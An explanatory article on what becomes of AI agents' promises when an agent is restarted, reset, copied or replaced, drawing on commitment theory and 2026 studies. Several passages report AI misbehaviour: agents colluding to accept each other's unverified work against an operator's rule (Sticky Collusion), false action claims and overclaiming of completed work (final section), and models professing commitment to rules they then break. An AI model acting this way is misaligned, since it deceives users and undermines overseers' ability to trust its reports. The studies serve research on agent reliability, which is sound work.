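# What happens to an AI agent's commitments when the agent is replaced

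## Commitments, roles and replacement: the basic model

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks and deals with people or other programs on somebody's behalf. Agents make promises as they work, and quite often an agent is replaced before it has kept them. Suppose a software company runs an agent that answers billing questions. On Monday the agent tells a customer that it will send a corrected invoice by Friday if she supplies her tax number by Wednesday. She supplies it on Tuesday. On Thursday the company switches to a newer model, which starts with an empty conversation history. On Friday the billing chat still responds as quickly as before, but the customer doesn't receive her invoice.

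Nobody in this story decided to break a promise, and the billing role (a role is a position with duties attached) was filled the whole time, but work stopped on one obligation that the previous occupant had taken on. Whether the promise still held after Thursday, and who owed the invoice on Friday, depends on details missing from the story, such as whose promise it was and whether anyone wrote it down. Researchers in multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how independent programs deal with one another, began building a vocabulary for these questions in the 1990s, long before today's language models, and most of it still applies.

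### What a commitment is

The central notion is the social commitment, which Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent (the promised action) if the antecedent (the condition) comes true. If the company is the debtor, the billing promise is C(company, customer, tax number supplied by Wednesday, invoice sent by Friday). The debtor could instead be the agent, and which of the two it is matters a good deal.

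Strictly speaking, the condition and the action are both states of affairs, and the notation doesn't specify who brings them about. If a clerk in accounts happens to send the invoice, that keeps the promise. A successor can therefore keep its predecessor's promise without becoming the debtor.

In AI, the word "commitment" has an older use, meaning an agent's attachment to its own plan. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, calls this psychological commitment and distinguishes it from social commitment, which holds between two parties and can exist regardless of what either believes or intends. Telang and colleagues similarly distinguish goals, which belong to one agent's private state, from commitments, which are public. The switch on Thursday erased the old agent's goal of sending an invoice, but the commitment remained because it is a relation between two parties. The agent held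 only a note of it, and a debtor that forgets a promise is still bound by it.

A commitment usually involves a third party, the group within which it arises. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, used the form C(x, y, G, p), where x is the debtor, y the creditor, G the group and p the thing promised. The group supplies the norms, and the debtor and creditor can take their disputes to it. An online marketplace plays this role for its buyers and sellers, and can penalise a seller who does not ship. In the same framework, a group is also an agent. It has a name and keeps its identity when its members change. A company can therefore be the debtor, rather than the employee or program that spoke for it.

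### How a commitment begins and ends

A commitment normally starts out conditional. On Monday evening, the company does not yet owe an invoice, but it will if the number comes. Once the condition comes true, the commitment is detached, which means the promised action is now due. A detached commitment is discharged when the action has happened and violated if the action can no longer happen in time. If the condition does not come true in time, the commitment is expired rather than violated, because the action never fell due.

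The action may come before the condition is met. For example, a merchant may deliver before the customer pays. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) treats a specification that rules this out as faulty, because it takes away freedom that independent parties ought to have.

A commitment can also end through one party's action, when the debtor cancels it or the creditor releases the debtor. For Telang and colleagues, cancelling a conditional commitment only terminates it, but cancelling a detached one violates it. A release ends the commitment without fault at either stage. So the software company could have withdrawn its offer on Monday without violating the commitment, but from Tuesday on it needed the customer to release it. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) sets out the same rules for planning software. In Singh's 1999 account,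 the surrounding group may also grant a release, and its policies determine how freely a debtor can cancel, anywhere from at will to never.

The life cycle has one more state, pending, for a commitment that the debtor has suspended and may later reactivate. Suspension is a deliberate act of the debtor, so an agent does not suspend its commitments by crashing or being upgraded. No transition in the life cycle occurs because the debtor stopped running, and a reset or an upgrade therefore leaves every commitment in the state it was already in. Working systems sometimes use more states (one proposed record of commitments for AI agents has nine statuses), but the ones above determine who owes what.

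### When a promise changes hands

Both the creditor and the debtor of a commitment can be replaced. Assignment replaces the creditor. For example, if a customer who is owed an invoice sells her business, the company then owes the invoice to the buyer. Delegation replaces the debtor, and it is the operation that matters most when an agent is replaced by a successor.

In Singh's 1999 paper, the new debtor or the surrounding group could delegate a commitment, whereas in his later essay the existing debtor does so. The difference matters little for people, since a debtor who wants to hand over a task is normally around to say so. It can be decisive for software, because the old agent may be gone by the time anyone thinks of the outstanding promise. If only the old debtor could delegate, the promise could not then be transferred. Under the 1999 rule, the successor can take it on, or the organisation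 can order it to.

A second choice is whether the old debtor remains responsible after it is replaced. In Singh's (2019) course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, the new agent replaces the old one as debtor, but the old one "remains ultimately responsible (in our work)". The qualifier in brackets implies that another model could release the old debtor.

One reason to keep the old debtor answerable after it delegates a commitment is that the creditor did not choose the new debtor and may not even know about it. If delegation freed the old debtor, it could escape an unwanted commitment by passing it to an agent certain to fail. Freeing a debtor also looks very much like a release, which is for the creditor or the group to give. But an agent that stays answerable for every commitment it has delegated can never fully retire. A reasonable compromise would free the old debtor only if the creditor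 agrees.

A further difficulty with software is that the old debtor may no longer exist to bear continuing responsibility. If the old debtor was a company, it can still pay a refund or send a replacement, but if it was a process that its operator has since deleted, nothing is left to be "ultimately responsible".

### A purchase on a numbered clock

These distinctions are easier to see with times attached. Cupid, a language designed by Chopra and Singh, describes commitments so that an ordinary database can compute their states. The database stores events, such as quotes, payments and shipments, with their times. A query over those events returns the commitments that are currently detached, discharged, expired or violated, so nobody has to keep a separate list of commitments. The published version of Cupid omits cancellation and release for brevity, so the example covers only creation and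 those four states.

*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simple purchase between a merchant and a customer. The merchant's quote creates the commitment. A payment within 10 time units of the quote detaches it, and a shipment within 5 units of the payment discharges it. "Within" means strictly before the end of the window, so if q, p and s are the times of quote, payment and shipment, the payment counts only if p < q + 10 and the shipment only if s < p + 5. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), which brings Cupid into a language for programming agents, keeps the same rule.

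Suppose the quote goes out at time 0 and the payment arrives at time 8, which is in time. The order must ship before time 13, so the latest it can ship is time 12. At time 10 the merchant replaces the agent that handles its orders, and nothing ships after that.

A missed deadline is the absence of an event, so it has no natural timestamp. By convention, Cupid gives the violation the time of the deadline, here 13. A query at a given instant counts only what has an earlier timestamp, so the violation first appears at 14. At 13, the commitment still counts as detached, even though a shipment can no longer satisfy it.

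| Time | State of the commitment | If the merchant is the debtor | If the old agent is the debtor and nobody delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Detached; shipment due before 13 | The merchant owes the shipment, and its new agent has 10, 11 and 12 in which to send it | The old agent owes the shipment but no longer runs; the new agent owes nothing |
| 13 | Detached, but any shipment is now too late | The merchant has missed its deadline | The old agent has missed its deadline |
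| 14 | Violated, with the stamp 13 | The merchant is in violation | The violation stands against an agent that no longer exists |

The second column is the same whoever the debtor is. It does not show the replacement at time 10 because the specification refers only to quotes, payments and shipments. The choice of debtor determines whether the party bound by the obligation can still act after the replacement. If the merchant is the debtor, the replacement is an internal matter and the customer need not know about it. If the agent is the debtor, there are three time units in which a shipment would still count but no running agent is bound to send one. The new agent might ship anyway, which would discharge the commitment, but the customer has no claim against the new agent.

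Delegation at 10 would fix this. The new agent would become the debtor, and the violation at 14 would count against it, with the old agent (or whoever stood behind it) still answerable under Singh's rule. The new agent would get no extra time, because the shipping deadline runs from the payment at 8. A successor that takes over at 10 has three units of time, compared with its predecessor's five, and one that takes over at 13 can no longer keep the promise.

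A missed shipment can also trigger a second commitment, whose condition is the violation of the first. Chopra and Singh add one to a similar quote, under which a merchant that fails to ship will refund 110 per cent of the payment within nine days. On the clock used here, a violation stamped 13 means a refund before 22. This remedy is workable if the merchant is the debtor, but if the agent is the debtor, a deleted program owes the customer money. A successor that learns of the missed shipment but treats it as a closed matter may also overlook the refund that is now due.

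In ordinary commerce, the merchant will nearly always be the debtor. An agent can plausibly be the debtor when a team of agents divides up work. One agent promises another to finish a module or check a result, and the promise is often in that agent's name alone.

In the next run, the customer never pays. The merchant sends the quote at 0 and replaces its agent at 10, and nothing ships. A payment at 10 would be too late. Cupid timestamps the expiry at 10, and a query returns it from 11 on. The commitment was never detached, so no one ever owed a shipment, and the commitment expired rather than being violated, whichever party was the debtor. In both runs, an outside observer sees a quote, a change of agent and no shipment. Only the record of the payment distinguishes them, so a successor without that record cannot know whether the commitment it inherited was violated or expired.

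The parties may have different records of a commitment. King and colleagues assume that each party works out the commitment's state from the messages it has sent or received. If a customer pays into an escrow account instead of paying the merchant directly, the customer can conclude that the shipment is due, but the merchant doesn't know about the payment until somebody forwards the news. King and colleagues give five rules for keeping the two sides consistent. Whenever the creditor can infer that a commitment has been created, detached or violated, the debtor must be able to infer it too. Whenever the debtor can infer that a commitment has been discharged or has expired, the creditor must be able to infer it too. The rules run in opposite directions because the first three inferences raise what the creditor expects and the last two lower it, and neither change should surprise the other party.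 Their method identifies which messages need to be forwarded to make these inferences possible, but it cannot make an agent forward them.

### Six ways to replace an agent

"Replacement" covers several kinds of event, which differ in how they affect the record that all this depends on. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) offers a useful way to sort them. It defines the continuing agent by its identity, its durable memory and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the harness (the software that runs the model and its tools), the host machine and the chat channels can all be exchanged while the agent continues. This is meant as an engineering boundary, not a claim about personhood. The purchase is again the test case, with the quote at time 0, the payment at time 8 and the change at time 10.

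A restart is the mildest case. The same program starts again with the same memory, and the quote and the payment are unchanged. Only time is lost, but a restart that lasts from 10 until 13 is long enough to break this promise.

In a context reset, the model and code stay the same, but the working conversation starts over. Only what the agent or someone else wrote to durable storage survives. Zhao and Zhao state that a transcript does not automatically count as memory, and that commitments enter memory only through deliberate policies for keeping them. A payment that the agent noticed in conversation but recorded nowhere else is forgotten, as the tax number was in the billing example.

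Replacing an agent's model can change what the agent does even when every record stays intact, because the new model may weigh the same note differently. Zhao and Zhao count such a change as a migration of the same agent, provided that its identity, memory and authority pass certain checks. They treat whether the agent behaves as it did before as a separate question. Both matter for an outstanding promise, because the checks can show that the note about the shipment arrived but not that the new model will act on it.

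A new member is a different agent, with its own identity and memory, that takes over the seat. Singh observes that one member of a team may leave and another join without altering the essential fabric of the team. That seems right, but it leaves open what happens to the leaver's unfinished promises, which the newcomer has no memory of.

Copying an agent raises the opposite problem, because two agents then remember the same promise. Both may fulfill it, or each may leave it to the other. Zhao and Zhao point out that a stable name does not help, because both copies carry it, and they cannot both safely act as the unique continuation of the original. One of their remedies is a counter that goes up at each transfer, so that cooperating systems can refuse orders with an old number. Another is a lease on authority, which is an exclusive claim on a task or resource that lapses at a set time unless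 its holder renews it. Teams of coding agents already use leases to keep two agents from working on the same job.

The last kind is a restored older version, which may be the most dangerous because the restored agent's memory is coherent but out of date. Suppose that at 10 the merchant restores its agent from a backup made at 7. The backup contains the quote but not the payment. From 11 on, the agent's query returns "expired", so it does nothing, which is correct given its record. The customer's record shows the commitment as detached, and from 14 as violated. Three of the five rules of King and colleagues now fail at once, because the customer can infer detachment and violation but the merchant's agent cannot, while the agent infers an expiry that the customer cannot. A context reset leaves a gap that a careful successor might notice, but the restored memory shows no gap, so somebody has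 to compare it with another record to find the error. Zhao and Zhao exclude this case from valid migration by requiring that memory extend its recorded history and never silently reset.

### The duties of a post and the promises of its holder

Replacement looks safer than it is partly because people tend to attach duties to roles. This habit is sound. In *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, Dignum and Dignum (2018) note that an organisation defines its structure over roles rather than individual agents, which gives it stability over time. A successor that takes on the role also takes on its duties. But these are standing duties, which differ in kind from a promise that a particular occupant made to a particular creditor.

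An example in Singh's 1999 paper shows the difference formally, although he used it for another purpose. He says each role comes with its commitments. In his example, a role in a group G requires its occupant, x, to be helpful to the other members. So x has a commitment to the whole group to follow a policy: whenever a member y asks for something, p, x will create a commitment to y to bring p about. Suppose y asked for p last week, and x created the commitment C(x, y, G, p).

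Agent x now has two obligations, the policy that came with its role and the promise to y that the policy produced. If z takes over the role, z also takes on the policy, but x is still the debtor on the promise. Singh also describes commitments that an agent can drop only by giving up the role or leaving the group, so x is no longer bound by the policy once it leaves. If x's departure also ends the promise, y loses something without having released anyone, and if the promise survives, y is owed something by an agent that has left. To avoid both outcomes, someone has to delegate the commitment to z, or the group has to have been the debtor from the start.

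In Cupid, Chopra and Singh make a similar distinction within a single offer, between a commitment as written (the general terms) and its instances (the particular obligations that arise under those terms). They describe a quote that is a standing commitment, under which each paid order creates a new instance that requires its own shipment. If three customers have paid under one quote, the merchant owes three parcels. A successor can learn from the quote how to treat a fourth customer, but it needs the events to tell whether any of the first three have received their parcels. Cupid identifies each instance by keys in the data, such as an order number, so a successor that has the events can find every open obligation without its predecessor's memory.

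Similarly, in the billing chat, a standing instruction to answer billing questions within a day passes to every new model the company installs, but that instruction never included the invoice due on Friday.

### Four questions about any replacement

In any system where agents come and go, what happens to an outstanding promise when an agent is replaced depends on four things.

An obligation may be recorded only in the old agent's conversation, in each party's separate messages, or in a store that everyone can read. Telang and colleagues assume that debtor and creditor always see a commitment in the same state, which they compare to putting a shared commitment store between the two. That assumption removes most of the trouble with escrow accounts and old backups, but it requires building and trusting such a store. The record also has to name the debtor, because a task such as "Ship order 7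 before 13" does not show whether the merchant or an agent owes it.

Someone may appoint an agent's successor, the successor may volunteer, or it may be the next process to start. Choosing a successor and transferring the old agent's commitments to it are separate acts, and a system can easily do the first and omit the second. If there are several copies, there is also the question of which one has the authority to act.

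Chopra and Singh show that a commitment with no time limit on the promised action can stay detached forever without being violated. After an agent is replaced, such a promise can therefore go unfulfilled without any query ever reporting it as violated. A deadline tied to another event has much the same problem if that event may never occur. For example, "two days after the next review" never arrives if the successor has stopped holding reviews. Chopra and Singh avoid this by counting deadlines only from the creation or detachment of the commitment itself. The deadline of a promise is also different from the end of a lease. When a lease runs out, another agent may take up the task, but the creditor has not released anyone from the promise.

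A debtor can create a commitment, and sometimes cancel one, by saying the right words, but as Singh remarked in 1999, it generally cannot discharge one that way. The promised state of affairs has to hold in the world, so the wording of the commitment matters. In Singh's example, making the sky green and making the sky appear green to the creditor are different commitments. Similarly, promising working code is different from promising code that a reviewer will accept. A successor therefore cannot tell from the word "done" in its predecessor's notes alone whether a commitment was discharged.

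## Promises that exist only in an agent's memory

The billing agent's promise was lost along with its conversation history. Some promises fail earlier, because the agent had no way to keep them when it made them.

### Promises the agent could never keep

A user asks a plain chat assistant to remind her to pay the rent tomorrow morning, and it says it will do so at nine. The assistant runs only when she writes to it, so nothing happens at nine. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "empty commitment" for any promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out.

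The test starts with a list of the agent's abilities: its tools, and whether it can act after its reply ends, schedule a future action, keep memory between conversations, and create obligations for other people. A promise is feasible if some sequence of those abilities would produce the promised action once the condition comes true, and within the promised time. Otherwise the promise is empty. The result depends only on the agent's configuration when it makes the promise, so an operator can check a single reply without waiting until the promised action is due.

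A capability failure is a promise to do something the agent has no tool for, such as emailing a summary when it has no access to email. A temporal failure is a promise to act at a time when the agent will not be running, and it has no scheduler. An agentive failure is a promise that somebody else will act ("A colleague will call you back") when the agent has no way to ask a colleague.

If an agent keeps no memory, its promise to remember something for the next conversation counts as a capability failure. This is also the case closest to replacement, because each new conversation resets the context and the agent is promising on behalf of a successor that will know nothing about the promise.

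A promise that exists only in an agent's memory may still bind the company that deployed the agent. If a utility's support agent tells a customer that a colleague will call, the customer may reasonably hold the utility to it. But nobody else at the utility knows about the promise, and once the agent is replaced, it will not be there to tell them.

An agent that has the right tool may still not use it. Tang and colleagues call a feasible promise anchored if the agent calls an enabling tool in the same turn, for example to create a promised reminder. Anchoring stores the promise outside the conversation, so it survives a reset. An agent may also claim to have already done something ("Reminder set") when no tool call did it, which they count as a false action claim.

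To measure how often this happens, Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests for later action to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The requests asked for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory across conversations. They tested the models in five setups. The first had no tools, and the second had only tools that leave nothing behind after the turn, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one lasting ability to those tools: a scheduler, a memory store, or a way to send tickets to a human team. Operators usually give a model its tools but rarely tell it whether it will run again, so they ran every setup with and without a short paragraph of facts about the runtime. They ran GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, separately.

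A reply failed if it contained an empty promise, a false action claim, or a feasible promise without the tool call it needed. These are the failure rates for a generic assistant, in per cent:

| Model | No tools, runtime not stated | No tools, runtime stated | Scheduler, runtime not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 24 | 15 |
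| Ministral 3 14B | 60 | 25 | 19 |
| The four together | 46 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 2 | 3 |

In the first column, 37.2 per cent of the open-weight replies contained an empty promise and another 8.7 per cent claimed an action that never took place. Requests to remember something failed most often. Without tools or runtime facts, 82 per cent of the replies to them failed across the generic assistant and a customer-support version. The support agent failed less often overall, but 27.3 per cent of the promises it volunteered were that someone else would act, against 1.3 per cent for the generic assistant. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly declined or told users how to arrange what they wanted themselves.

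Telling open-weight models the runtime facts cut their failures by 20.9 points when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Knowing that it cannot act between messages does not seem to make a model more likely to set the reminder. Explicit instructions to schedule the action or decline it worked better without tools (40.6 points), but with a scheduler they also made models refuse more reminders they could have set. The largest reductions came from checking each reply and having the same model rewrite the ones that failed, which cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler. The rewritten reply withdraws the promise, though, so the user still has no reminder.

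The measured failure rates are probably too high. The automatic checker tended to flag replies that human annotators read as refusals or questions. If every such disagreement counts as a success, the 46 per cent rate could be as low as 31.5 per cent. More than half of the requests came from templates, and these led to more failures than requests taken from real voice commands. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. Empty promises were rare in 2023 and 2024 logs of chat assistants without tools, perhaps 0.4 per thousand replies after a human check, because few users asked for anything to happen later.

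An agent may drop a promise held only in its memory even when the promise is feasible. In the group chats in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), five models dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. This happened in 8 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

### Replacing one of two partners

When two agents make an agreement, each keeps a memory of it, and replacing one agent removes one of those memories. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined what the remaining agent does after such a replacement, although in that case the two agents shared a practice they should never have adopted.

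Two agents, Alice and Bob, play repeated episodes. In each one, both check a Python function against its specification and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange evidence, with each agent limited to two messages of 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log of tool calls. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so rejecting is the only verdict that follows the rule. But an agent earns ten points when its verdict matches the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earns those points.

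Fresh agents reject each other's summaries. In pairs that never received a reward, Cahyono saw no episode in which both agents accepted. When the reward was on, many pairs gradually began accepting each other's summaries. Cahyono treated the practice as formed once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the pair's history and continued from it with different changes. The experiment used 15 such histories for each of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

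After one change, the agents no longer saw a reward or any review of their verdicts. When neither agent was replaced, GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted each other's work in 78 per cent of episodes, or 56 per cent if a notice told them the reward had ended. Pairs of the other two models stayed at or close to 100 per cent with or without the notice.

Cahyono combined the swap with an unannounced stop. Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, so that in effect a newcomer took over under the old name, and let the pair continue for up to five episodes. The GPT-6-Luna agent that kept its memory accepted unverified work in 107 of 146 verdicts (73 per cent), while the newcomer accepted it in none of 146. In a separate set of runs, Cahyono told the remaining agent that its partner was new and had no memory of the earlier episodes. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 106 of 146 verdicts (73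 per cent), and the newcomer again in none. None of the remaining agent's stated reasons for its verdicts mentioned the replacement. Cahyono tried the announcement only on GPT-6-Luna. After an unannounced swap, the remaining agent accepted unverified work in 99 per cent of verdicts with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini, and the newcomers never accepted it with either model.

Cahyono found no explicit agreement in any of the GPT-6-Luna histories, so the 73 per cent describes a tacit practice. The practice was not a legitimate obligation either, because it broke an operator's rule that the two agents had no authority to waive. Cahyono thinks the agent had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, which has little to do with loyalty to a partner. The newcomer's refusals need similar caution. It knew nothing of the practice, but a written rule also required it to refuse, and a newcomer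 to an honest agreement would not have that reason to stay out.

The experiment does show that the practice depended on memory. Wiping both agents' memories ended it in every history. For GPT-6-Luna, deleting the past chat alone was enough to end it, while deleting the agents' private reflections left mutual acceptance at 66 per cent. Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to accept summaries still did so in 22 of 23 episodes after Cahyono deleted the chat containing the agreement, compared with 11 of 50 for pairs that had never openly agreed. An explicit agreement apparently leaves traces in other parts of the memory, such as the reasons given for earlier verdicts.

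Newcomers learned the practice only from the reward. When the reward stayed on, the practice resumed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which two new agents developed it that quickly. Even with the reward on, no pair resumed the practice in the first episode after the swap, because the newcomer always began by rejecting.

These results all come from one game, in which agents kept their whole transcript in context, and from pairs that adopted the practice fairly quickly. A small pilot in which GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code gave the same lopsided result after a swap, with 25 acceptances in 50 verdicts for the remaining agent and none in 50 for the newcomer.

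Suppose Alice and Bob had made a legitimate agreement to check each other's reports every Friday, and an operator then replaced Bob. Alice might go on checking the new Bob's reports, but the new Bob would have no reason to check Alice's, because it never promised to and does not know that the old Bob did. Strictly speaking, Alice made her promise to the old Bob, so somebody would have to assign that promise to the new Bob and delegate the old Bob's duty to it. If the agreement exists only in memory, only Alice knows there is anything to transfer, unless the new Bob can recover its duties from a public record or a ledger that the old Bob wrote. After a replacement like this, an agreement held in memory can bind at most one side, even if the new agent has the same name as the old one.

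### One agent's memory under another's persona

An agent usually has a name and a persona, which is a fixed prompt that describes its character. An operator might hope that keeping the persona preserves the agent. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) separated persona from memory by moving memories between agents with different personas.

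Alisch and colleagues simulated a world in which fifty agents with no assigned goals wrote to one another on three social platforms and kept their own memories. For the memory transplants, they added one more agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They gave its memory to saved copies of twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also gave the authoritarian agent the memories of those twenty. Each hybrid then worked through 40 tasks that yield 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

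On a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme reading, ordinary agents averaged about 0.19 and the unaltered authoritarian agent scored 0.90. An ordinary persona with the authoritarian memory scored 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with an ordinary memory scored 0.57. Giving an ordinary agent either the authoritarian memory or the authoritarian persona therefore moved it more than half of the way towards the authoritarian agent, and memory had a slightly larger effect than persona (p = 0.02).

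Memory more clearly outweighed persona in a running world. Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, left their personas unchanged, and restarted the world for 24 hours. By then, the authoritarian agent had become inactive. The ordinary agent took no actions after receiving the authoritarian agent's memory and history, while an unaltered copy took 49. The authoritarian agent took four actions with the ordinary agent's memory and history, while its unaltered copy took none.

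In another exchange, the researchers moved the memory and history of an agent called Leonard to a different agent. They did not change the memory of Mary Taylor, his regular correspondent. Mary then addressed no messages to Leonard's old seat, compared with 574 in the unaltered run, and 30 to the agent that now held his memory. The old seat, running on the other agent's memory, still sent Mary 272 messages because it still followed her posts on the platform. The list of accounts it followed was stored outside the agent's memory and stayed with the seat.

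None of these experiments tested a promise. The twenty pairs all share one authoritarian donor, one world and one model, and the live exchanges cover a handful of agents for about a day each. Persona also mattered nearly as much as memory on the 40 tasks. But a persona prompt written at the start contains nothing that happened afterwards, so an agent with Leonard's persona and somebody else's memory may sound like Leonard in places, though it cannot know what Leonard agreed to.

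### The same files under a new model

An operator who changes the model could load the persona and memory into the new one. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that preserves behaviour, using standing rules rather than promises to a particular creditor. The researchers gave three open-weight models the same persona and the same three short memory notes about occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 multiple-choice compliance problems from 12 regulated domains. The researchers first asked how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then presented the case, then challenged its answer. A separate model judged the resulting 5,760 runs, which covered four conditions with five repeats each.

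After the challenge, Gemma4-31B still chose a compliant option in 97.1 per cent of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5 per cent and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8 per cent. Switching between GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5 points. Two sessions with the same model differed by at most 0.8 points. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference.

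These effects are small. The 95 per cent interval for the 2.5-point shift runs from 0.1 to 5.3, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also wrote the memory by hand and gave the same one to every model, so their measure of drift is the difference between two models reading identical files. An agent whose memory had accumulated under one model might change more when moved to another, or change differently depending on the direction of the switch.

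When Kang and colleagues removed the persona and memory files but kept the task's own rules, Gemma's compliance fell by 5.8 points, while GLM's and DeepSeek's did not change significantly. They also tried adding a note saying that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity, values and experience had not. The note had no significant effect on any of the three models.

When asked in advance, every model in every run said it was strongly committed to the rules, including in the runs where it later broke them. The question was general, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific one might have revealed differences between the models. Still, an operator who asks a new model whether it will keep its predecessor's commitments should expect the answer to be yes, and will learn more by testing what the model does under pressure.

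## A simulated settlement that keeps duties in a public record

An agent that loses its memory also loses any promise stored only there. The obvious remedy is to record promises somewhere the agent cannot lose them. For *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement that works this way. They restarted, replaced and misled its agents, and checked each time what happened to the agents' duties.

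### What the ledger does

In these experiments, Copperhollow has five inhabitants. Their standing duties are to draw water and to mine, haul and deposit ore. An inhabitant can only attempt an act, and a program outside the agents checks the attempt against the state of the simulated world. If the act is possible, it goes into an append-only ledger, where new entries can be added but old ones never change, and so becomes part of the settlement's history. If it is impossible, the agent receives a refusal with a machine-readable reason, for example that the load is already at its destination.

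The check does not depend on who is acting or what the actor believes, so a successor's haul counts exactly as its predecessor's would have. The ledger also records each duty once the settlement has disclosed it to the agents. Each entry for completed work identifies the specific item the work used up, such as one lot of ore, so the researchers could get an exact count of any work the settlement had accepted twice.

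The inhabitants' original programs, which Marsden and colleagues call the native minds, are deterministic software, not language models. Each keeps a private store of beliefs. A known weakness is that they receive refusals but don't use them when making decisions.

Marsden and colleagues fixed five properties in advance and looked for them in every run:

- The settlement has one accepted history, which no agent can split or privately redefine.
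- The ledger refuses every invalid attempt and gives a reason.
- An agent's duties can be reconstructed from the ledger alone, without anything from the agent's memory.
- The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a claim that a duty is done when the world's own record of progress contradicts it.

None of the five requires anyone to do any work. A settlement of five idle agents would have them all.

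### Killing the agents in the middle of a task

To test restarts, Marsden and colleagues killed native minds partway through a task, at minute 65,604 on the game's clock, and reattached them as fresh sessions ten game-minutes later. The settlement disclosed their duties again from the ledger, and the ledger accepted the first new act at minute 65,624. This happened in all three runs, and the ledger did not accept any work twice in any of them.

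This is close to a context reset. After a similar loss of memory, the billing customer didn't get her invoice, but the settlement lost only twenty minutes because its duties had never depended on the agents' memory.

A twenty-minute delay hardly matters for a standing duty, but it could matter for a promise with a deadline. Suppose an agent was killed fifteen minutes before it was due to deliver a promised load of water. The new session would have learned of the promise with five minutes left, and its first accepted act would have come five minutes after the deadline. Marsden and colleagues also do not say whether the new session's first accepted act in the experiment finished the interrupted task or started something else. This is the missing detail one would most like to have, because a half-finished haul is the closest thing in the experiment to an outstanding promise.

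An agent can also lose track of its work without dying. In another experiment, Marsden and colleagues removed the part of the native mind that decides which observations to keep as lasting beliefs. The average belief store grew from 817 entries to 44,021, and the settlement's accepted acts fell from 16.7 a week to 5.7. These agents formed no beliefs about their own work that the ledger had accepted, whereas intact agents formed 12 to 18 per run. The agents could no longer tell from their own memories what they had done, but a successor could still have read it in the ledger.

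The reverse error, in which an agent takes finished work for unfinished, occurred by accident. The native minds generate speculative beliefs during a simulated sleep, and in each of three runs one of these was a false belief that a delivered lot of ore was still lying loose. The minds tried to haul it again 813, 835 and 836 times over the week. The ledger rejected every attempt because the lot had already arrived, which kept the haul from counting twice but did not correct the belief.

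### Replacing every mind with a language model

The native minds share code with the settlement, so the results so far might depend on them. Marsden and colleagues therefore ran twelve weeks with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, acting for all five inhabitants, an arrangement they call the panel. Each inhabitant had its own loop of calls to the model, and each call included the settlement's disclosures and recent events as context. The program that made the calls saved nothing, so killing it erased the panel's memory.

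The twelve runs were split evenly among a quiet week, a restart, conflicting testimony and a contested lease. Another twelve runs, with native minds and the same starting seeds, served as the comparison. In the three restart runs, the relaunched panel had only the information the settlement provided. Again the ledger accepted no work twice. After the kill, 99.9, 91.8 and 98.6 per cent of the panel's gradable statements agreed with the ledger.

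The native minds and the panel ran the settlement in separate runs, so the panel never took over from native minds partway through a week. Every replacement in the study was a fresh mind of the same kind. An operator who upgrades an agent usually puts a new kind of mind in charge of duties that the old kind left unfinished. Nobody has tested this in Copperhollow, but the restart result gives some reason to expect that it would work, since a relaunched panel knows no more about the past than a newly installed one would.

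Over the twelve runs, the panel claimed 2,581 times that a duty was done, and every claim was true. This is almost no evidence for the last of the five properties. The settlement checks each claim against its record of progress in order to reject false ones, but there were none to reject, so a faulty check that accepted every claim would have produced the same figures. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the property as one that held without being "load-tested".

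Such a check would catch more misleading reports from most agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the database in nearly ten thousand simulated customer-service conversations. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of the failures. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. In *RUIBench* (2026), which had coding agents operate robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 per cent of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9 per cent.

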